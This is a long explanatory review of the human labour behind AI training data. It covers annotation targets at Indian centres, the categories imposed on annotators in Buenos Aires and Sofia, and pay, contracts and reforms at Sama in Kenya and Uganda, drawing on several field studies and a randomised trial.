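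The client may sometimes be right, because an hour's trial on unfamiliar data can underestimate what annotators will manage a month later. It can also overestimate it, as a senior manager at headquarters complained, because nobody can keep up the first hour's speed all day, every day. If an annotator starts at 50 tasks an hour and slows by 5 per cent every hour, she finishes about 337 tasks in eight hours instead of 400. The hourly trackers would not necessarily show this slowdown, because an annotator who has to reach 25 before lunch will try to log 25, however tired she is.

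Managers also had reasons not to push clients too hard over targets. Centres grew by delivering reliably and then asking for more work at monthly and quarterly reviews, so a manager who refused a target of 70 tasks an hour might soon be asking the same client to pay for another team. Veera DF, for example, started with five annotators on one client's project in 2012, and ten years later more than 1,500 people worked for that client.

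In *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)*, a short article for the German political foundation FES, Chandhiramowuli reports that a senior annotation manager in India called six seconds the industry standard for drawing a box around an object. That is 600 boxes an hour. One manager's remark does not prove that the standard exists, but a supplier who believes in it will find it hard to negotiate for ten seconds.

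None of the disputes in the study involved an annotator speaking to the client, but annotators could control their own pace. BehanBox's *India’s AI Boom Runs On Women’s Unpaid Care And Cognitive Labour* (2026) describes outsourcing centres with targets of 120 tasks an hour, or 30 seconds each, and strict limits on bathroom breaks. Chandhiramowuli told BehanBox that some workers finish the hourly target slightly early and use the spare minutes as "micro breaks". With a target of 25 tasks an hour, someone who takes 2.2 minutes per task gains five minutes. Workers would be sensible to keep quiet about these breaks, since the firms that Wang and colleagues studied raised the daily target once most of a team could reach it.

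### Skipped tasks

Counting also affected which data the annotators labelled. Teju, an annotator at Veera DF, had to decide whether two products in online shops were the same. She could not tell whether one was a film or a video game, and several colleagues who read the descriptions were not sure either. One colleague, Ram, told her to skip the task because the managers would call a meeting and lecture them if their accuracy dropped.

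Ram's advice makes sense arithmetically. Suppose an annotator gets 100 tasks, of which 96 are clear and four are 50-50 guesses. If she answers all of them, she can expect two errors and an accuracy of 98 per cent. If she skips the four, she will score 100 per cent and save time, but the client will get four fewer labels.

The skipped tasks may be the ones whose labels the client needs most, because product matching only came to annotators when the software could not do it with enough confidence. Skipping is sometimes right, since no label is better than a guess if nobody can tell whether a product is a film or a game. It would help the client more if annotators explained why they were unsure, so that it could supply a better description or change the instructions, but fear of a bad count discourages them from spending time on this. The researchers did not measure how often this fear led people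 to skip tasks, so its effect on the finished data is unknown.

Annotators at both centres regularly tilted their screens towards a neighbour to ask whether a bottle was Coke or Dr Pepper, or whether a shopper was picking up an apple or putting it back. Many worked on the same project for months or years and came to know the shops, roads and products well. An annotator in Hyderabad told BehanBox that after years of correcting maps she could find her way around parts of London from memory. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues think such annotators could help check whether a dataset covers enough different cases. That is plausible, but neither centre had tried it.

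### Why centres count

Much of this counting is useful. The centres needed someone on duty at all hours, and a team lead cannot arrange that without counting people. The client was on another continent, so daily figures gave it some assurance that the work would arrive on time. This assurance helped the centres win contracts, which brought office jobs to towns that had few.

The hourly tracker also exposed problems early. If the tool was slow or somebody had a question, the count dropped and the team lead could step in within the hour. Das, a junior team lead, said that an annotator with a target of 250 products who had matched only 30 or 40 by the end of the morning would rush in the afternoon and make mistakes. The line about the three-hour failure protected the team from blame for the missing work.

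Numbers can even support the annotators' case. If a whole team exceeds the baseline for checking bills seven days in a row, as in the altered table, the baseline is probably wrong, and a manager can take the table to the client. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues want clients and managers to accept that every count is partial and reflects somebody's priorities, but they do not want to abolish counting. Counting would keep most of its benefits if annotators helped set the baseline and could ask for leave without lowering their score.

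### Promotion, and two years on a CV

Many of the team leads and managers had started as annotators. A team in a large project had eight to ten members, with a team lead and one or two assistants, so annotators had a few posts to aim for. More posts opened when a project grew, which gave annotators an interest in the sales pitches too.

Annotators found it harder to show outside employers what they had learned on the job. Gowri, who labelled insurance data for a company in Chennai, told BehanBox that she left after 18 months because the role had no future. She then applied for 20 jobs in eight months and got none. Beena, who had spent two years at an annotation company in Hyderabad, asked it for a certificate covering only one year because she had not been promoted and thought two years in the same role would look like stagnation.

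## Who decides what a label means: Buenos Aires and Sofia

An accuracy rate compares an annotator's labels with answers that someone has already judged correct. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) examines who makes that judgement. In June and July 2019, the researchers observed the work at two annotation firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and sometimes took part in it. They also held 24 interviews, with 17 people at the two firms, four managers of annotation firms in Iraq, Kenya and India (two of them together), and four staff of a Berlin computer-vision company that uses labelled images.

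Both firms practised impact sourcing. The researchers chose them partly because such firms were the most willing to give them access, and partly because they expected power struggles to be most visible among vulnerable workers. They found very little open struggle, and annotators hardly ever questioned a label.

### An hourly wage and a price per picture

The Buenos Aires firm employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor districts in and around the city. It paid them a steady salary with benefits, at the legal minimum of 1.70 dollars an hour, or about 270 dollars for a 160-hour month. That left them far below the poverty line. Prices in Argentina rose by nearly 54 per cent that year, so a wage that stayed the same would have lost about a third of its value. Staff also complained about fixed shifts and having to work in the office.

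The Sofia firm had three salaried employees and a pool of about 60 freelancers, all refugees and migrants from the Middle East. It paid the freelancers by the picture, and sometimes by the annotation, at rates that depended on the project and its difficulty. Most worked from home at hours they chose. Most of those interviewed were satisfied with the money and the flexibility, but many wanted steadier work.

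Miceli and colleagues give no prices for Sofia, so their study doesn't show which group earned more. Sofia's annotators were paid per picture, so working slowly lowered their hourly earnings. At 50 cents a picture, for example, an annotator who needs five minutes for each earns 6 dollars an hour, and one who needs ten minutes earns 3. In Buenos Aires both would have earned 1.70 an hour.

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022), a later study that includes the same Argentine firm under the name Alamo, describes why people valued the job. Several came from families that had relied for generations on informal cleaning and building work. One of them, Nati, became an annotator after she and her mother had both lost their jobs. She was soon made a reviewer and later moved to the quality department. Alamo hired people who needed the work, and a project manager said that it preferred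 to turn away applicants who could find jobs elsewhere. This is almost the opposite of the Indian firms' demand for an engineering degree.

Alamo's workers had won their permanent contracts by organising, and in 2019 they were bargaining for a better health plan and the right to work from home. They got home working in 2020, after the pandemic began. They had much less influence over what the labels meant.

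### Damaged cars

For one project in Sofia, a Spanish client provided photographs of damaged cars, step-by-step instructions and access to its own annotation tool. For each photograph, the annotator picked the damaged part from a list, such as a door or a tyre, outlined the damage, and then chose its type and severity. The client had named all these categories and forbade the researchers to publish them because it saw them as a strategic advantage.

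Eva, the firm's founder, believed the pictures would train an app that customers of insurers or car-rental companies could use to report damage. Ali, who chose and briefed the five remote annotators and checked their pictures every day, did not know what the project was for and had not asked. He thought the instructions contained everything the team needed. Annotators in Sofia commonly knew little about machine learning or how their labels were used in it, whereas the Indian graduates Wang and colleagues interviewed at least knew they were teaching cars to see.

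Annotators sent their questions to Ali in a chat channel. When their labels diverged, he called them into the office to work side by side for a few hours, and Eva dealt with the client. This gave the client more uniform labels. But the severity of damage depends on what the labels are used for. A rental company may have to repaint a scratch that a driver would ignore. An annotator who knew that the labels might affect an insurance claim could have asked which standard the client wanted. Because the client keeps its scale secret, outsiders can't tell whether the instructions addressed this.

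### Vehicles at a petrol station

In the second project, unlike the first, annotators could choose their own categories. A large Argentine corporation had set several annotation firms the same test and planned to hire the best. It gave each team camera footage from a petrol station and asked it to count the vehicles and sort them into non-overlapping categories.

At the Buenos Aires firm, three annotators, a reviewer, a team lead and Nati, the quality analyst, met to count the vehicles in the first hour of video. Some lost count within minutes. The team lead suggested settling the categories first, so that each annotator could count only one kind of vehicle, and the group quickly agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. The annotators then proposed pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, which the team lead and Nati approved. They were still unsure whether an SUV was a car and whether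 ambulances and police cars needed their own categories.

Miceli and Posada describe what seems to be the same project and add that the client wanted the names in "neutral" Spanish, free of local idiom. This is difficult because everyday words vary by country. An Argentine calls a city bus a *colectivo*, while *camión* means a truck in most countries but often a bus in Mexico. This was the only project they observed at Alamo in which annotators helped create the categories.

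Nobody in the room felt free to decide what the labels meant. Nati said that the team tried to guess what the client would value most. Elisabeth, the reviewer, recalled an earlier project in which she was certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she then concluded that she had been wrong all along. The team passed its doubts about the vehicles up the usual hierarchy.

Miceli and colleagues take this as a sign of how much authority the client had, since the team asked what the client wanted rather than what the video contained. Another, simpler explanation is that the firm was competing for a contract, so guessing the buyer's wishes was part of the job. Whether an SUV counts as a car also depends on the client's purpose, which the video doesn't show. A company that sells diesel needs to know about trucks, while one that plans parking bays needs to know about length.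 A sentence from the client about the purpose would probably have settled most of the team's questions.

The scheme did include the annotators' proposals, and the work went much faster with one person for each category, but nobody checked anyone else's work. An SUV could appear twice in the total if the person counting cars and the person counting SUVs both included it. Nati saw this problem, but she said the client would not pay for a second count. She also saw a chance to sell the client quality measurements and, with them, more hours of work. Miceli and colleagues do not report which firm won the contract.

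### Faces in a phone gallery

For the third project, a Bulgarian computer-vision company sent the Sofia firm everyday photos, such as selfies, family groups and a child holding a cat. Eva said they were for a facial-recognition model for mobile phones. She did not know where the photos came from or whether the people in them had agreed to this use.

The client's instructions fitted into an email. Annotators had to draw a box round every face and label it male or female. They then chose an age group (0 to 2, 2 to 16, 16 to 65, or over 65) and one of seven ethnicities (Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican"). They also gave each picture five keywords of their choice.

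On this list, a sixteen-year-old fits two age groups, and a Nigerian can only be labeled as American. Annotators have no way to record doubt. The annotators came from the Middle East, but the list has no separate entry for people from there. The email did not explain whether "Caucasian" was meant to include them.

Yet the three annotators reported no difficulty. Ali was surprised that the researcher found the task hard, and zoomed in on the skin around a woman's eyes to show how he could tell she was over 65. He said it was the one project nobody had asked him about. Eva called it one of her most controversial projects, but said that when in doubt, the firm would follow the client's interpretation, which usually made the most sense. Anna, an intern assessing the firm's social impact, thought that clients preferred a supplier that asked few questions, and that the staff lacked the words to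 explain such categories to people with a different native language.

The client named the categories, and no disputes arose. It got its labels quickly and without queries, but had no record of which faces annotators had labelled by guessing.

The interviews are better evidence of what the annotators did than of what they thought. Eva had proposed whom to interview, most of the annotators spoke limited English, and colleagues sometimes interpreted for them. An annotator who calls the work easy may mean that the tool is simple, or may not want to criticise a client in front of the person who hands out the jobs.

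### Imposed meaning

Miceli and colleagues call what they saw the imposition of meaning. In their account, people higher up choose an interpretation, which passes down through the firm until annotators attach it to the data as a label. They borrow the idea from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who called the authority to make one's own classification look legitimate and natural "symbolic power". Such a classification is arbitrary in Bourdieu's sense, meaning that someone could have drawn the lines elsewhere and that where they fall depends on the interests of whoever had the authority to draw them.

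This runs smoothly because people believe that the categories are self-evident, as Ali thought about the faces, and that the client knows best, since it knows the product and pays for the work. Several layers of checking then remove any other interpretations that remain. At both firms, annotators took their doubts to a superior far more often than they discussed them with each other, and hardly anyone recorded who had decided what. If a label later harms somebody, it is hard to find the person responsible. Miceli and colleagues therefore want dataset documentation to name whose product the dataset serves, who drew up the categories and who settled disagreements.

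Hardly any finding could count against the concept of imposition. If annotators object to a category, that counts as imposition, and if they find it obvious, that counts as imposition so successful that nobody notices it. But annotators and clients may also agree because both know what a bus is. The concept is most useful where other people would plausibly have defined the labels differently, which is much more true of the seven ethnicities than of the car doors.

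### What 210 sets of instructions contained

Miceli and Posada looked for the same thing in 210 instruction documents. They also held 55 interviews, 41 with data workers at Alamo and on three platforms that recruited in Venezuela, and the rest with managers and clients. They registered on the platforms and did some of the tasks themselves. Their title uses the philosopher Michel Foucault's word "dispositif", which means a network of rules, habits and objects that together make people behave in a certain way.

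*The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) describes both studies as observing one organisation, and several of the same people appear in both under the same code names, so the evidence on Alamo is not independent confirmation. The evidence from the platforms and documents is new. The documents came from workers, the platforms and internet searches, so they show what instructions can contain but not how often they contain it.

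Many of the categories made sense mainly in the United States. "Foreign language" meant any language except English, and every example of a "mail truck" was a US postal service vehicle. In one task, Latin Americans sorted faces into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous. In another, annotators labelled the face in a box as male or female, and used "other" only if the box contained no face. The instructions for a task on racist images said that an image mocking the murder of Jews did not count as racist.

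Commercial aims shaped some definitions. In a task for a social media company, a post counted as "building awareness" if it promoted a restaurant or a brand, but not if it was about the writer's own life. Definitions of hate speech were based on the groups that US law protects, so they left out social class. Miceli and Posada suspect legal motives, but they infer this from the texts and no client told them so.

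Gonzalo, a Venezuelan annotator, said his client would not accept "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latin American reads it differently. The definition in one of the hate-speech documents includes negativity towards a protected group, which seems to cover that sentence. If his task used similar wording, the disagreement was over how the client applied its own rule, and an annotator cannot settle that by reading the instructions more carefully.

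On the platforms, nobody explained such decisions. Documents warned that careless workers would lose access and pay, and software checked the answers in three ways. It gave people the same item twice to check consistency, compared their labels with ones already on file, and, as far as the researchers could establish, treated the most common answer as correct. If seven of ten annotators followed the American definition and three went by what they would find hateful themselves, the software would mark down the three. Annotators wrote one another guides in Spanish to translate the English instructions and help people stay with the majority.

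One of the three platforms ran unpaid week-long courses with Latin American coaches. A worker named Cecilia learned there that she had to think like a machine. The coaches explained that if she labeled a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car might treat it as one.

### Whose bias

Much research traces labelling errors to the annotators, for example to their political opinions, and proposes ways to detect and correct the errors. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) reject three assumptions behind that work. The first is that there is one true label and bias is a deviation from it. They argue that every dataset already contains somebody's view of the world. The second is that annotators are free enough to put their own opinions into the data, when in practice they follow orders or risk losing their jobs. The third is that personal judgement always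 makes data worse, when an annotator who disagrees may have spotted a fault in the instructions.

Their example of a problem that better data cannot solve is Facebook's rule that users must go by their real names. In 2015 Facebook's software rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans. More Indigenous names in the training data would have reduced the errors, but someone would still have decided what counts as a real name and whether the company needed the rule.

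Fieldwork can test only the second objection, and the three projects only partly support it. The client chose the seven ethnicity categories and the age cutoff of 65, but Ali and his colleagues decided which ethnicity to assign to each face, and an annotator judged age from wrinkles. The study does not show how much of the error in the finished labels came from the client's categories and how much from the people who applied them, because Miceli and colleagues did not compare different annotators' labels or ask anyone else to label the same faces.

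Studies that do compare labels find that they depend partly on who the annotator is. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021), a literature survey by researchers mostly at Google, cites evidence that among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely than men to identify it as abuse. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) lists studies that link annotators' backgrounds and beliefs to systematic differences in how they label toxic language, sentiment and political stance. These are mostly judgements about text, which leave more room for interpretation than labelling a car door. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) also cites research in which demographic traits predicted an individual's labels poorly.

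*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) reports a test closer to the Sofia pictures, using a fixed scale of skin tones. Trained annotators used the scale reliably and learned to discount the lighting. Their region still influenced their labels, but a group drawn from many regions matched what the scale's makers had intended. *Skin Deep* (2023) found that the kind of data and the set-up of the annotation process also affected how much people agreed. Both the categories and the annotators therefore affect the labels, and hiring different people can correct only for the annotators' influence.

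A newer review, *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), also supports the view that annotators hold back. It covers 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and finds that workers who might go unpaid suppress their own view and guess what the client wants. Posada is one of the review's eight authors, so this support is not wholly independent.

### The case for one shared reading

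Eva, one of the managers, said that mistakes usually came from people interpreting the same picture differently, and rarely from laziness, so a firm had to bring everyone to the same understanding. Dean, an engineer at the Berlin company, defined noise as whatever did not fit the guidelines, and said the guidelines were based on what the customer wanted to do.

Suppose two annotators split a hundred pictures of the same dent, and one always labels it light while the other always labels it severe. A program trained on their labels gets fifty examples of each answer, and nothing in the labels shows that the annotators disagreed about the word. A single agreed threshold, even a debatable one, gives the program a consistent distinction to learn. Annotators at both firms also found their work easier with clear instructions and fewer categories, and the petrol-station team was uneasy without them.

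Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) make the strongest version of this argument in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful should let annotators disagree, but a social media company enforcing a written policy needs labels that follow the policy, whatever the annotators think of it. Detailed guidelines do raise agreement sharply. People can also criticize a written rule, which they can't do with annotators' unspoken opinions. Denton and colleagues want annotators' experience to count for more, but they accept that a company may restrict its role when enforcing a policy.

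This is a better defense of the car-damage instructions than of the list of face categories. Labels for car damage could be checked against repair bills. A stranger's ethnicity cannot be determined from a photograph, so if three annotators agree on "Latino", that shows they share a habit, not that the label is correct. People also need to see a written rule to criticize it, and the Spanish client would not let the researchers publish its categories.

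A shared reading of the labels can include the annotators' views as well as the client's. In one set of instructions for labeling road scenes, the original rule covered pedestrians sitting on the ground or on a bench but overlooked people who sleep in the street. A later update added a label for pedestrians lying down. Annotators in Caracas or Buenos Aires could have pointed out the omission at once, but that platform did not let them suggest changes to the labels.

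Alamo wrote instructions together with its largest client, an e-commerce corporation, but only project managers and team leads took part. One such project was meant to teach software to recognise forged identity documents. Annotators had to photograph their own identity cards and those of relatives, then alter some of the photos to make fakes. They signed consent forms, but some were uneasy and asked what the pictures were for. A manager had to persuade them that nothing bad would come of it, without revealing much of the client's idea, because Alamo had signed a confidentiality agreement.

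## Sama in Kenya and Uganda

Sama hired poor or excluded people by the thousand, while the annotation firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia hired them by the dozen or the hundred. Leila Janah, who thought jobs would help poor people more than aid, founded Sama as a non-profit in 2008 and developed the idea of impact sourcing with the Rockefeller Foundation. Sama later became a for-profit company, and Janah died in 2020.

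In an undated announcement of job cuts among its North American office staff, Sama said it had lifted more than 60,000 people out of poverty. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar figure from Sama, which by early 2023 counted some 65,000 people it had "impacted". Only 15,083 of them had worked there, while 41,157 were employees' dependants and 9,312 had taken a short course in digital skills.

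A randomised trial found that a referral to Sama raised earnings by more than a third. Researchers who visited its offices three years after the trial ended found low pay, contracts of one to three months and sexual harassment, but these findings don't contradict the trial's result.

### Training, a referral, or neither

For *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (2021), Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft enrolled 1,115 applicants to Sama's free training course. The course took five hours a day for ten days and covered basic computer skills, the kind of tasks Sama did for clients, and job applications. Applicants had to be between 18 and 35, have a high-school certificate and speak good English. Sama looked for applicants through partner organisations in poor neighbourhoods. Participants' average age was 24, half were women, and about 60 per cent were unemployed.

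The researchers randomly assigned the applicants to three groups. The control group got no training and could not apply again for a year or two. The training-only group took the course but could not apply for a job at Sama's own office. The referral group took the course, and the trainers then referred them to Sama, which still interviewed them as usual. This group was the largest because Sama won a big contract during the trial and for three months wanted every trainee to be eligible for a job.

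Interviewers phoned everyone at the start, after about 16 months and after about two and a half years. The first calls were in April 2017, according to *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials. In the table, the last two columns show earnings, unemployment and hours as differences from the control group.

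| | Control | Training only | Training and referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 281 | 286 | 548 |
| Answered after 16 months | 91% | 91% | 62% |
| Answered after 2.5 years | 85% | 79% | 86% |
| Monthly earnings after 16 months, in Kenyan shillings | 11,716 | −596 | +3,485 |
| Monthly earnings after 2.5 years | 13,440 | +2,033 | +4,973 |
| Unemployed after 16 months | 35% | +6 points | −10 points |
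| Unemployed after 2.5 years | 30% | −1 point | −10 points |
| Weekly hours after 2.5 years | 27.3 | +0.7 | +6.0 |

At 16 months the interviewers missed nearly 40 per cent of the referral group, largely because these people were at work. Once the interviewers started to call outside working hours, they reached as many of the referral group as of the control group, so the later figures are more reliable. The drop-out percentages may be slightly off, because they cover 1,204 people at the last survey, more than the trial enrolled.

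After two and a half years, the referral group earned 37 per cent more than the control group. This average includes everyone with a referral, though only half of them ever worked at Sama. If the whole gain came from working there, the job raised those workers' earnings by about 10,000 shillings a month.

The referral group also worked 22 per cent more hours, so its hourly earnings were only about 12 per cent higher, and most of the gain came from having more work. In 2020 the average package for entry-level staff at Sama was $301 a month including benefits, about 2.5 times the formal minimum wage. That is about $1.50 an hour for 22 nine-hour shifts.

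People in the referral group also rated their lives half a step higher than the control group did on a ladder from 0 to 10, and their savings were 59 per cent larger. When Kenya restricted movement in March 2020 because of Covid-19, the control group's income fell sharply, but the referral group's did not, because Sama's staff could work from home. Only about a fifth of the final interviews took place after that date, and the earnings gain is much the same without them.

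Sama also claimed that its employees' earnings rose 3.6-fold on average when they joined. In the trial, the control group's average monthly earnings also rose about 3.6-fold, from 3,686 shillings at the start to 13,440 at the end, though hardly any of them had worked for Sama. The match is presumably a coincidence. But people apply for free training when they are out of work, and many of them would have found work anyway, so a figure like Sama's needs a control group.

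Women gained more than men. After two and a half years, women with a referral earned 60 per cent more than women in the control group, while men with a referral earned 26 per cent more than men in the control group. The percentages make women's relative gain look a little larger because women without a referral earned much less than men. Women also gained more in shillings, at least at 16 months, when a referral added 3,920 a month for women and 2,886 for men.

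Training alone did not clearly raise anyone's earnings. At 16 months the training-only group was somewhat worse off than the control group, most clearly on a measure that gives extra weight to people with little or no income. Atkin and colleagues think the course gave people hopes of a technical job but no way to get one, so some stayed unemployed while they waited. The men later settled for other kinds of work and caught up with or passed the control group, but the women did not. The organisers had told the training-only group that they could apply to Sama after about a year, then extended the trial and kept them out. Atkin and colleagues doubt that this explains why the group was worse off, because people they interviewed later had done even worse.

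This result matters for Sama's count of the people it had "impacted", which included thousands who had taken only a short course.

The trial also provides the best evidence on how workers fared after leaving Sama. By the last survey, about 13 per cent of the referral group had worked there and left, and they earned roughly 8,000 shillings a month more than the control group. Atkin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that experience at Sama helped them earn more elsewhere. That is possible, but only about 60 people had left, and Sama had selected them through interviews, so they might have done well without that experience.

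### Inside the offices in 2023

In April and May 2023, Muldoon and colleagues visited two Sama offices in Nairobi and one in Gulu, a city of about 200,000 people in northern Uganda where Sama was one of the largest formal employers. Senior managers had invited them, and the company chose most of the interviewees and provided the meeting rooms. So the researchers also looked for current and former workers on their own, and did not reveal these workers' identities to Sama. Some had lost their jobs as content moderators for Meta, and others' contracts were not renewed while they were trying to form a union, so they had more reason than most to criticise the company.

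Each year Sama calculated a living wage, the pay that covers a decent life for a worker and their family. For Kenya in 2022 this was 27,469 shillings a month, or about $201. One annotator's payslip showed a base wage of 23,805, 13 per cent less. Another said newcomers started on 20,000. In Uganda the lowest-paid staff reported earning between 620,000 and 800,000 Ugandan shillings, while Sama's living wage for Gulu was 819,495. A senior manager said everyone reached the living wage once bonuses and benefits were included. Another senior employee thought the company liked to use the flexibility in the numbers to pay a little less.

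Annotators at other firms probably earned even less. One manager put Sama's wages at 10 to 15 per cent above the market rate, and people who had worked for its competitors said it was among the better employers.

Managers said most staff had yearly contracts, but most of the workers said theirs ran for one or three months, and a few had contracts for a single week. When a project shrank, Sama put people "on the bench", where they waited without pay for the next project, sometimes for months. The company employed between 2,000 and 4,000 people in East Africa. According to managers, about 1,000 people were on the bench at any time, another 2,000 had finished the training course, and about 40,000 had applied. The annotators knew that managers could easily replace anyone who complained.

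Annotators worked from eight in the morning to six in the evening, with an hour of breaks. Software recorded whether they were working, idle or looking at another window. Those who missed their target sometimes had to stay an extra hour without pay, or come in for five or six unpaid hours on Saturday. Six unpaid hours on top of a 45-hour week cut the hourly wage by about 12 per cent.

Several interviewees said that male managers offered women jobs in return for sex, and workers at two offices called this common. One worker said that managers put pregnant women on the bench shortly before they were due to give birth, so that Sama would not have to pay for three months' leave. She said this had happened to five to seven of her friends. It is not known how often either practice occurred.

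Sama's hiring had also drifted from its mission in places. In Gulu, almost everyone the researchers met had a bachelor's degree, and managers said they now hired only graduates because graduates learned the work faster. Graduates can be poor and unemployed too, but school-leavers there no longer had much chance of being hired. By the company's own figures, its hiring in Nairobi was closer to that mission. Of the people it hired there under its impact programme, 70 per cent had lived on less than $1.90 a day and 76 per cent had been unemployed or underemployed.

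Sama called itself a bridge to better jobs. In 2017 Janah wrote that employees often stayed only a little more than a year. By 2023 managers were aiming for three to four years and said many people stayed longer than five. The company offered online courses in programs such as Excel, and help with CVs and interviews. But it had placed few people in better-paid jobs elsewhere, and it had not surveyed former employees about where they went for some time. Several annotators thought annotation skills were useful only at other annotation firms. Many believed that what they had learned about communication and office work would help them elsewhere, if they could find jobs to apply for.

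Many workers were still grateful for the job. Some had used their wages to pay off debts, save, study or support their parents and siblings, and those who had been there for years described it as life-changing. Others took out loans to get through the month.

Muldoon and colleagues blame competition for low pay and short contracts. Clients can move work to another continent over a small difference in price, so a firm that pays workers more or gives them longer contracts risks losing business. Sama also had to satisfy investors, from whom it had raised $14.8 million in one funding round and $70 million in a later one. The researchers used industry norms, not Sama's accounts, to estimate the returns those investors wanted, and they report that the main backers of the larger round were willing to accept lower margins. Their argument about clients is more convincing, because managers enforced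 strict discipline in the belief that clients demanded it, and some of the better conditions at Sama existed because particular clients had asked for them.

### From nought to five to three

The fieldwork contributed to a project that scores employers out of ten for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Sama scored 0 in August 2023. Over the next few months it raised basic pay to its living wage, promised 12-month contracts as standard, stopped monitoring screens, began a campaign against sexual harassment and set up ways to prevent unpaid overtime. Its score rose to 5 by December, then fell to 3 in a second assessment (Fairwork, 2025).

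Conditions did not necessarily get worse between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 Sama earned some of its points for promises, whereas in 2025 the assessors counted only changes that had taken effect. They could not confirm seven of the 24 promises from 2023. Sama did not let them visit its offices or survey its staff, so they found 32 current and recent workers through unions, personal contacts and a public call on social media, a method that probably favoured people with complaints. A missing point means only that the assessors lacked evidence, which was harder to get without access to the company.

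| | Spring 2023 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Mostly one or three months | As long as the project; no permanent jobs |
| Lowest basic pay in Nairobi | About 20,000 shillings a month | 30,805 shillings a month |
| Screen monitoring | Yes | No |
| Unpaid overtime | Common, according to workers | Against the rules, though workers still reported it |
| Time between projects | Unpaid | Unpaid |
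| Recognised workers' body | None | None |

Sama has raised pay, but it was slow to keep wages up to date. Until August 2025, its lowest monthly wage in Gulu was 819,495 Ugandan shillings, the living wage it had calculated for 2022. It then raised this wage by about 4 per cent. Fairwork also found that Sama's living wage calculation left out the cost of food for dependants, which is usually a poor household's largest expense.

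Sama also began to count meetings, corrections and wellness sessions as paid time. It exempted new mothers from night work for five months after they returned from leave, and it stopped blaming annotators for errors that its own annotation software had caused. The company also began to set daily targets automatically from the team's average output. Slower annotators will tend to miss these targets, as they did at the Indian firms.

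Annotators still had little say over decisions. Sama adopted a policy that allowed them to join a union and bargain collectively, but took no steps towards a collective agreement. Managers ran the meetings where staff could raise concerns. Workers said that if they asked for better pay or shorter hours, managers told them they could quit. They feared that they would not get another contract if they complained, and Sama promised not to use records of complaints when deciding on renewals. It also promised to let workers review its use of AI at work twice a year. Workers could bring a colleague to the meeting held when their contract ended, but nobody from outside the company. Sama paid no severance when it let a fixed-term contract expire.

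### Why the findings fit together

Atkin and colleagues compared a referral to Sama with whatever other work young people in Nairobi could find, and 30 per cent of the control group had none. Muldoon and colleagues judged the job by whether it offered a living wage, a secure contract and a workplace without harassment, a test that a job can fail even if it is much better than the alternatives. At the end of the trial, the referral group earned an average of about 18,400 shillings a month, a third less than the living wage Sama calculated for 2022. That average includes people without work, but the annotator with a payslip for 23,805 shillings also earned less than the living wage, despite having one of the better jobs in the trade.

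Workers on short contracts can also stay for a long time. Entry-level staff stayed for an average of 25 months, according to 2020 figures. A worker on three-month contracts would sign about eight in that time, worrying each time that there would not be another. Their earnings over those 25 months would look steady in a phone survey. The trial did not measure contract length, promotion, harassment or influence over targets, so it cannot confirm or contradict the fieldwork's findings on them.

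The study measured life satisfaction, which rose. This agrees with the gratitude that many workers expressed and counts against reading the fieldwork as an account of misery alone. Averages can also hide harm to a minority of workers. If managers harassed one woman in twenty, women's average earnings would hardly change, and a woman whose pay had risen by 60 per cent would have more to lose by reporting the harassment.

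Timing may also explain some of the difference. The trial ended in 2020 and took place only in Nairobi, so it did not cover the graduates in Gulu or how Sama treated its staff after the company took on more investors.

Neither study shows how much Sama reduced poverty. Sama had tens of thousands of applicants and would have filled its jobs without the trial, so referrals mostly affected which young people got them. The city gained from the jobs that would not have existed without Sama, but nobody has measured how many there were.

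### Sama among African suppliers

Sama is one of 17 firms on a map by Pidoux and colleagues that covers 43 of Africa's 55 countries. Six of the firms have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe, and one each in the Middle East and South-East Asia. Some, such as Sigma AI, have no office on the continent and send work to people who do it at home. Most of the firms' clients are in North America and Europe.

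The map's employee counts are unreliable. It lists Africashore with more than three million employees, more than Walmart has worldwide, and Majorel Kenya with 82,000, which is probably the figure for a whole international group. Sama has about 3,000 workers in Kenya, close to the 3,800 the map lists for Hugo, but the map cannot be used to rank the firms beyond that.

Pidoux and colleagues distributed a questionnaire through the moderators' union, and 48 of the 68 respondents who named an employer had worked for Sama. Nearly all the respondents were content moderators, and Sama stopped doing that work in March 2023, so their answers about the company must mostly describe the time before its reforms. Of the 15 respondents whose contracts had lasted less than three months, 14 had worked for Sama, while those from Majorel Kenya more often had contracts of six to twelve months. Pay varied more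 at Sama than at its competitors. The lowest earners in the survey worked there, as did all nine respondents who made over $500 a month. Of the 63 respondents who listed problems at work, 43 named limited chances of promotion.

A survey from December 2025 covers more annotators. For *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) put ten questions to 134 data workers in Kenya, 120 of whom labelled data. They posted the questionnaire in a messaging channel run by a local data workers' collective and did not pay respondents. The respondents may not be typical, because they had all joined an activist group's channel and had time to answer. Mophat Okinyi, a former annotator and quality analyst at Sama, worked on both this survey and the union's, so the two are not fully independent.

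The most common pay band was $200 to $300 a month, which 42 of the 134 respondents reported. Kenya's national average was about $540. Sama's lowest wage in Nairobi, about $238, falls within that band, even though about half of the respondents had four to six years' experience. This modestly supports the managers' claim that Sama paid slightly above the market rate. Women in the survey worked shorter hours, earned less and had less experience than men.

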